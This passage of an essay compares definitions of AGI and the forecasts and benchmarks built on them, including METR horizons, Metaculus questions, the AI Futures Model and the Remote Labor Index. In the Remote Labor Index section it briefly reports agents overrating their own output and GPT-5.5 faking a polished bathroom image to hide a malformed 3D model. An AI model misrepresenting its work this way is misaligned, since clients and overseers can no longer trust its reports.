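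People also drop the definitions when they repeat the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the same gap but describes the earlier milestone as performing most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

Some of the 2023 answers already look too cautious. The researchers gave all but six of 39 narrower tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was among the six, but AI solved one within three years.

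### A newer survey

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the results of a 2024 repeat of the survey as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events).

The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition fixes the professionals' performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better AI assistants. It leaves out how much time the professionals get and who writes the system's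 scaffold.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The expert date assumes AGI arrives this century, so it is earlier than the date when AGI becomes more likely than not. A rough interpolation from the panel's other figures gives around 2057 for that date.

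The panel's short-term forecasts suggest these dates may be too late. The experts expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. The panel's poor record on benchmarks is a reason to expect AGI by this definition sooner than 2050, although it doesn't show how wrong the panel is about whole occupations.

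### Five steps to superintelligence

Some forecasts can't be scored. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich's team grades its own predictions each year, but to grade this one it would have to choose a definition after seeing the result.

Splitting AGI into milestones helps with this and lets forecasters model how one advance speeds up the next. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses five milestones. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress.

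| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can do all the coding at a company building AGI, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can fully automate AI research and development, with research taste equal to the top human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Ahead of the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
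| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at nearly every cognitive task |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. The thresholds set by the "twice the gap" definitions depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, estimates that the top researcher's taste is about four times the median researcher's. A SIAR would then need taste 4 + (2 × 3) = 10 times the median if the gap is a difference, or 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times if it is a ratio.

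*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the AC differently, as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This can be a lower standard. Suppose the engineers could build 100 features a month without AI, the AI could build 110 without them, and together they could build 250. If the company had to choose, it would keep the AI, but it would lose more than half its output by laying off the engineers. One version of the definition also sets a budget of 5% of the company's computing power.

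The project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, not AC, and the two could be years apart. In December 2025, Lifland gave only a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within three years. The model's dates for TED-AI are also less well founded, because it translates ability at AI research into general ability only "very roughly".

### Turning hours into a date

The simplest way to forecast an AC is to extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a horizon long enough to replace the coding staff. If H is the current horizon, H_AC is the required one and D is the time the horizon takes to double:

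time until AC = D × log₂(H_AC / H)

In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's forecasts with Lifland, estimated that the doubling time D was four months and that an AC would need an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Reaching that from the 3.1 hours METR had measured by May 2026 would take 9.3 doublings, or about 37 months, which puts the AC in mid-2029. Kokotajlo had previously required a horizon of three years, which would add about six months.

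The project's full model uses the required horizon to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) an AC needs. It then simulates when a company will have that much. Shortages of chips, money or energy can slow the simulated progress, and AI that helps with research can speed it up.

In the model, the horizon can also become infinite on a particular date. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and a system that does so would have no finite horizon. The trend can reach infinity by a given date only if the doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The one-year horizon then arrives after about 25 months, instead of 37 with a constant four-month doubling time.

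If people can split very long projects into shorter ones, as Ngo believes, the last doublings would be easy, which supports some acceleration. But a machine could outperform people at every length without an infinite horizon on METR's scale. People often fail at very long projects, so it could beat them while succeeding well under 80% of the time. The project acknowledges that the argument depends on how one interprets horizons, and lets users of its model choose a constant doubling time.

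### How much is guesswork

The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the model's settings and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". The required horizon is one of the guesses. By the summer of 2026, the project was no longer sure that any finite horizon would correspond to an AC.

It now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

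The current uplift is itself disputed, as the table shows. Each row uses the same target of 20.

| Evidence for current uplift | Uplift | Doubling time | Time until AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of a METR study | 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The top and bottom rows are probably both biased. People who expected AI to help were less likely to join METR's study, while Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much it helps them. Even so, the AC date from the same formula can shift by almost three years, depending on which evidence a forecaster trusts.

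The project also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the settings for each method. The project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### From December to the summer

In December 2025, Lifland's median date for an AC was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. These dates were later than the project's earlier ones mainly because it had changed its model, not because AI progress had been slower than expected. By April, Kokotajlo had brought his median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland had brought his forward to mid-2030, because of faster growth in time horizons and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6. Their dates for TED-AI also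 moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

The summer revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the forecasters' medians for an AC fall between 2027 and 2030, and the model's median is June 2028. A third forecaster, who joined for this revision, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

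The project also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. If a government or company slowed development, an AC could arrive years after the predicted date without showing that the forecast was wrong.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can predict when the first "weakly general" and "general" AI systems will appear. The table gives the main requirements and the latest available forecasts, from about July 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the rules for "general".

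| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Language puzzles, and a 75th-percentile score on SAT maths | An average of 90% on exam questions in many subjects, and a programming test |
| Practical task | Play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a detailed model car with a robot |
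| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The two questions differ in more than the degree of ability their names suggest. The model car requirement makes the "general" date partly a forecast about robotics, which most current definitions of AGI leave out. The weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more, so it could get every SAT answer right and still not qualify.

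Rules like this may explain why the date for the weaker milestone kept moving later while models improved. In mid-2023 the median forecast was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By late 2024 it had moved to December 2026, and by about June 2026 to June 2028, before moving earlier again to September 2027. The median for the "general" milestone went from April 2030 in early 2025 to April 2033 in February 2026, then moved earlier to November 2030.

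Both questions require "a single unified software system". Under Metaculus's rules, the system must not be "cobbled together" from separate parts that each handle one of the listed tasks. A model in one general scaffold should qualify, even if it uses subagents, as long as they are copies of the same model with different instructions. A program that sends SAT questions to one model and video games to another should not qualify.

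It is less clear whether self-built scaffolds meet the rule. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for each puzzle game were specialised, but the whole system applies to many problems, which seems to be the rule's purpose. The rule may also be too easy to satisfy, because a developer could train one network on exactly the listed tasks and it would count as unified even if it weren't general.

### Months-long projects and remote workers

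METR's short briefing *AGI* defines the term as AI that can take over nearly all desk work and do it as well as an expert, even on "complex, months-long projects". Unlike most definitions, this one includes how long the work takes people. Three months of work is about 500 hours. If leading models can already complete software tasks that take people a 40-hour week, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 500 hours in about 13 months. They would then meet the definition only for software, and only at the success rate used to measure the trend. If that rate is 50%, it is well short of expert reliability.

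METR also mentions economic definitions, such as world growth of 10% a year. Growth depends on much more than what machines can do, including how quickly companies adopt them. The 35 people who answered a related question on Metaculus gave a median forecast of 7.4% growth five years after AGI. If they are right, growth would still be below the 10% threshold five years after a system passed Metaculus's own test for AGI.

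The drop-in remote worker is a more direct economic milestone. It is an AI that a company could hire much like a remote employee, by giving it accounts, instructions and colleagues, without redesigning the job around it. The idea has no standard test, but an AI wouldn't qualify if engineers had to write new scaffolding software for each job. It would also have to learn the job from feedback, as in Ng's proposed test, and be cheap enough for an employer to want it.

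### One machine against every milestone

Suppose a company builds a machine with the following features:

- It is one model in a general scaffold, and it can start copies of itself as subagents.
- It writes more and better software than the company's engineers could without AI, but its research taste is only that of a median researcher.
- It outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly every task in 95% of desk occupations. It learns a new post within days, but on projects longer than a month it loses track of what it has agreed with colleagues.
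- It costs half as much as the people it would replace.
- It has no robot body, and its training data included hundreds of SAT exams.

| Milestone | Verdict | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, in Kokotajlo's wording | Pass | The company would give up its engineers before the machine |
| Superhuman or Superintelligent AI Researcher | Fail | Its research taste is only average |
| TED-AI or superintelligence | Fail | It doesn't match the top experts |
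| Every task or every occupation (2023 survey) | Fail | It can't do physical work |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Fail | It falls short in 5% of desk occupations |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Fail | It has seen too many SAT exams |
| Metaculus, general | Fail | It can't assemble the model car |
| METR's AGI | Fail | It can't manage projects that last months |
| Drop-in remote worker | Pass | It can take over most desk jobs for less than a salary |

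Small changes to the machine would alter several of these verdicts. Adding a robot arm that could assemble the car might make it general by Metaculus's definition without improving its desk work. If it could complete longer projects, it would meet METR's criterion but still fall short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition because of the remaining 5% of occupations. If its price rose to three times a salary, few employers would want it as a remote worker, but it would remain within the institute's cost limit.

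## Testing the claim that AGI is already here

The imaginary machine passed two of nine milestones, so its maker and a critic could agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Arguments about real systems in 2026 were much the same.

### Four claims of arrival

Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the most careful claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They assumed that people have general intelligence, in varying degrees, and asked whether the evidence we accept from people would also qualify a machine. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical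 reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which Chen and colleagues considered unnecessary because so few people make any. They judged that leading language models had met the first two tiers. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" such systems are generally intelligent.

The reply *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two differ, since a bright ten-year-old has general intelligence by any ordinary standard but doesn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

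In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that success on benchmarks doesn't imply general intelligence, because each benchmark tests specific abilities under controlled conditions. This objection is strongest against the expert tier. We trust an olympiad medallist to count the mugs on a table because human abilities tend to go together, but leading models still make mistakes on questions like that.

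The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital (2026) had been blunter in January, declaring in *2026: This is AGI* that "AGI is here, now" while admitting that a definition had proved elusive. It called long-horizon agents "functionally AGI", with coding agents as the first example. In April, at the conference described in *AI Ascent 2026* (Sequoia Capital, 2026), one of its partners named models, tools and harnesses as the three ingredients that had finally come together. Sequoia is therefore applying the term "AGI" to a model inside a scaffold.

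The research firm Forrester wrote down its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Its analysts announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "competent AGI", the lowest of four stages, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, published after Astra came out in September 2026. But a system at that stage only has to be effective within one domain and under close supervision, so it could qualify without meeting Forrester's general definition.

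Forrester's evidence is also weak. The competent stage includes carrying out related tasks over several days, but the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. Forrester credits Astra with writing its own Python libraries during the test, but Astra did that in Duke University's PRO-LONG scaffold and scored 62.7% in a different one. Forrester's analysts admit that what Astra learns "dies with the run" and that it needed OpenAI's memory features to do so well.

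NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Greg Brockman made the same claim, but his OpenAI colleague Jakub Pachocki called Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

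| Claim | People compared | Time | Tools | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* commentary | From ordinary speakers to people with PhDs | Conversations and exams, so mostly hours | Little or none for such tests | Little beyond a prompt |
| Sequoia | None named | "Long-horizon", with no fixed length | Essential | Essential |
| Forrester | None named | Days | Existing tools and ones the machine builds | OpenAI's memory features, with close human supervision |
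| Huang and Brockman | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Forrester accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, and Chen and colleagues complain that sceptics make a new prediction of failure after every success. Some sceptics deserve this criticism. But OpenAI published its charter's definition of AGI in 2018, so anyone who finds that a system falls short of that definition isn't moving the goalposts.

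### Is only the scaffolding missing?

People who believe AGI is here often explain a model's failures by what surrounds it. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a common response that the "raw" intelligence already exists and needs only the right scaffolding to turn it into an agent. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. With the right information and tools, today's models can do every kind of thinking that cognitive work requires, as well as people can.
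2. They fail at whole jobs because they lack lasting memory, access to the workplace and a way to keep going.
3. Ordinary software can supply all of these.
4. So the intelligence that AGI requires already exists, and only the scaffolding is missing.

The best evidence for the claim that AGI is already here is that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when the scaffold preserved the model's reasoning. The model was evidently already capable of the reasoning the benchmark requires.

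Todd thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill, which would make the argument's opening premise false. He also argues that finding the right scaffold is a large part of the challenge, so if nobody has built it, we don't yet have AGI.

Todd wrote when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were current, and his examples of skills that models lacked have dated quickly. He noted that leading models couldn't finish Pokémon games, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished one. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Todd also said that models often failed at simple web navigation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

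The strongest answer to Todd's point about raw skill is that the gaps he named are closing within months. But new models closed much of the distance. If the spring's models had already been intelligent enough, better scaffolds should have closed the gaps. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below Astra even with the same memory features, though the two models played different games. This suggests that the gaps were real but temporary, which counts against the claim, made in the spring, that only scaffolding was missing.

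Some of the other gaps Todd identified remain. He doubted that models could manage anything lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Agents can now finish week-long programming jobs, but there is little evidence that they could manage a contractor. Models also still misread pictures that people find easy.

The best reply to Todd's point about the difficulty of scaffolding is that people no longer have to invent much of it. The features that helped Astra come with OpenAI's products, and strong models can write their own tools.

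That answer creates a new problem for the argument. If suitable scaffolds are easy to get, companies should already be able to automate whole jobs, and they have a strong financial reason to try. Where AI systems still fail, either the right scaffold is hard to find or the skill is missing, and in both cases Todd is right about today's systems. The argument works for particular tasks such as the puzzle games, but it doesn't show that a system able to do most cognitive work exists.

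### Paid work from real clients

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated adverts, product designs and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few long projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

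Three human evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote. The machine passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects it passes. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement because some work had met every item on a detailed checklist and still wasn't professional.

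| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

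The November scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Astra, the model that prompted the September announcements, matched the professionals on about one project in five.

The agents' equipment improved along with the models. In the original study, they used either a command line or a tool for operating a computer screen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in the July tests, Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, each with a screen-control tool and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. An agent had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip if it needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

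The testers also added a critic because the working agents tended to overrate their own output. The critic was a separate agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. An employer would expect a professional to notice a corrupt file or a missing page without this help, so the critic supplies some of the judgement that the job requires.

The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects better models, better scaffolds and larger budgets, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is directly comparable with Fable 5's 15.8% only if the two had similar set-ups. The increase is still too large to attribute to a change of scaffold alone, since most scaffold changes achieved little in other tests.

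Fable 5's spending limit was $150, less than the median price of a project. This is close to capping the agent's spending at what a person would be paid, which is a suitable limit for testing a claim that AI matches people. On the cheapest projects, though, the agent could cost more than the freelancer.

Human judges make the test slow, but replacing them would have inflated the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, which is the sort of computer work that agents still do badly.

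The July results also weaken the case for measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Agents did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. At least outside software, this favours Steven Byrnes, who argued against Richard Ngo that the kind of task matters more than its length.

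### From freelance projects to "most economically valuable work"

A score of 41.3% falls short of "most" even within the sample, and the test is less demanding than OpenAI's definition in several ways. A tie counts as a pass, whereas the definition requires AGI to outperform humans. Every project counts equally, regardless of value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects accounted for only $1,720 of the total value of $143,991, or 1.2%. Each brief also contains everything the worker needs, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants.

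The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded back-end programming, because evaluators couldn't easily check it on their web platform. Models are good at programming, so adding the omitted work could raise or lower the total.

If the index represents half of all remote work, a machine that matched people on 41.3% of that half would need to match them on about 59% of the other half to reach a majority overall. Nobody has measured whether any machine can. But the charter's definition isn't limited to remote work, and once nursing, building and cooking are counted, current systems clearly fall well short of "most".

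This could change soon for the projects in the index. The odds of success (the ratio of passes to failures) rose about 27-fold between the October 2025 and November 2026 results. If they kept rising at that rate, the best score would pass 50% within two months.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work support the same conclusion as the index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged six models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research, using the standards they apply to colleagues. No model met the standard for an employee. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the jobs, because a person would still have to finish a research article that was missing a third of its requirements.

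### Should people stop saying "AGI"?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term "AGI" is no longer useful. She compares it to a cloud that looks like a single point from far away. In the early 2000s, when every system was narrow, pointing towards the cloud was enough. Today's systems are inside it, beyond some definitions and well short of others. One person may now use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with tools, while another means an AI that could run civilisation without people.

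Toner would have people name the milestone they expect to change the world, and explain why:

- Fully automated AI research could make AI improve explosively.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI that maintained its own energy and chip supplies would no longer need people.
- Conscious AI would change how we ought to treat it.

For systems far beyond today's, she suggests "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but still distant enough to be useful.

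Todd also prefers precise milestones, but he gives a good reason to keep the usual meaning of "AGI". Most people who use the term mean a system more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine with narrower abilities remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do nearly everything would be more like an addition to the workforce. If people call today's systems AGI, they may conclude that AGI turned out to be no big deal and ignore warnings about what comes next. A stable meaning also lets people compare survey answers and forecasts over time.

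Replacing the term "AGI" doesn't specify the test conditions. Toner's milestone "as adaptable as humans" leaves as much open as the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI. But each of Toner's milestones comes with a consequence that helps a tester choose the conditions. A tester worried about job losses should cap the machine's budget near a worker's wage, while one worried about automated AI research should allow whatever an AI company would spend and the best scaffold the company could build.

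Toner's approach is better for a law, a contract or a forecast. "AGI" can still name the general subject, as "intelligence" does, but nobody could announce that it had arrived on a particular day.

### Which definitions current systems meet

The table applies the main definitions to the best systems of December 2026.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, in the *Nature* commentary | Met | Models converse well and pass expert exams |
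| Sequoia's "functionally AGI" | Met | Coding agents already work on long tasks |
| DeepMind's "emerging AGI" | Met | It requires only the ability of an unskilled person |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Roughly met | It requires one domain and allows close supervision |
| OpenAI's charter | Failed | Agents fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and much paid work is physical |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Failed | It requires mastery of all ten domains, including vision and lasting memory |
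| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Failed | It covers nearly every task in every desk occupation |
| METR's AGI | Failed | No system has shown expert reliability on projects lasting months |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Probably failed | It must work alone for weeks across most fields |
| DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks" | Can't be judged | It names no people, tasks or time |
| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Can't be judged | It has no list of tasks |
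| DeepMind's ten faculties | Can't be judged | Good tests don't exist for several of them |
| ARC Prize's definition | Can't be judged | It doesn't say which resource "efficiently" refers to |
| Ngo's 1-hour AGI | Can't be judged | It sets no machine budget, and nobody has run the comparison with experts |

The undecided definitions need different kinds of work. ARC Prize could settle much of its case by naming a resource. DeepMind would have to choose tasks and recruit people to do them, which takes far more work. Ngo's definition needs a budget and then a large experiment, but a 1-hour test would be feasible, since ten experts each spending an hour on each of 100 tasks would take only 1,000 hours in total.
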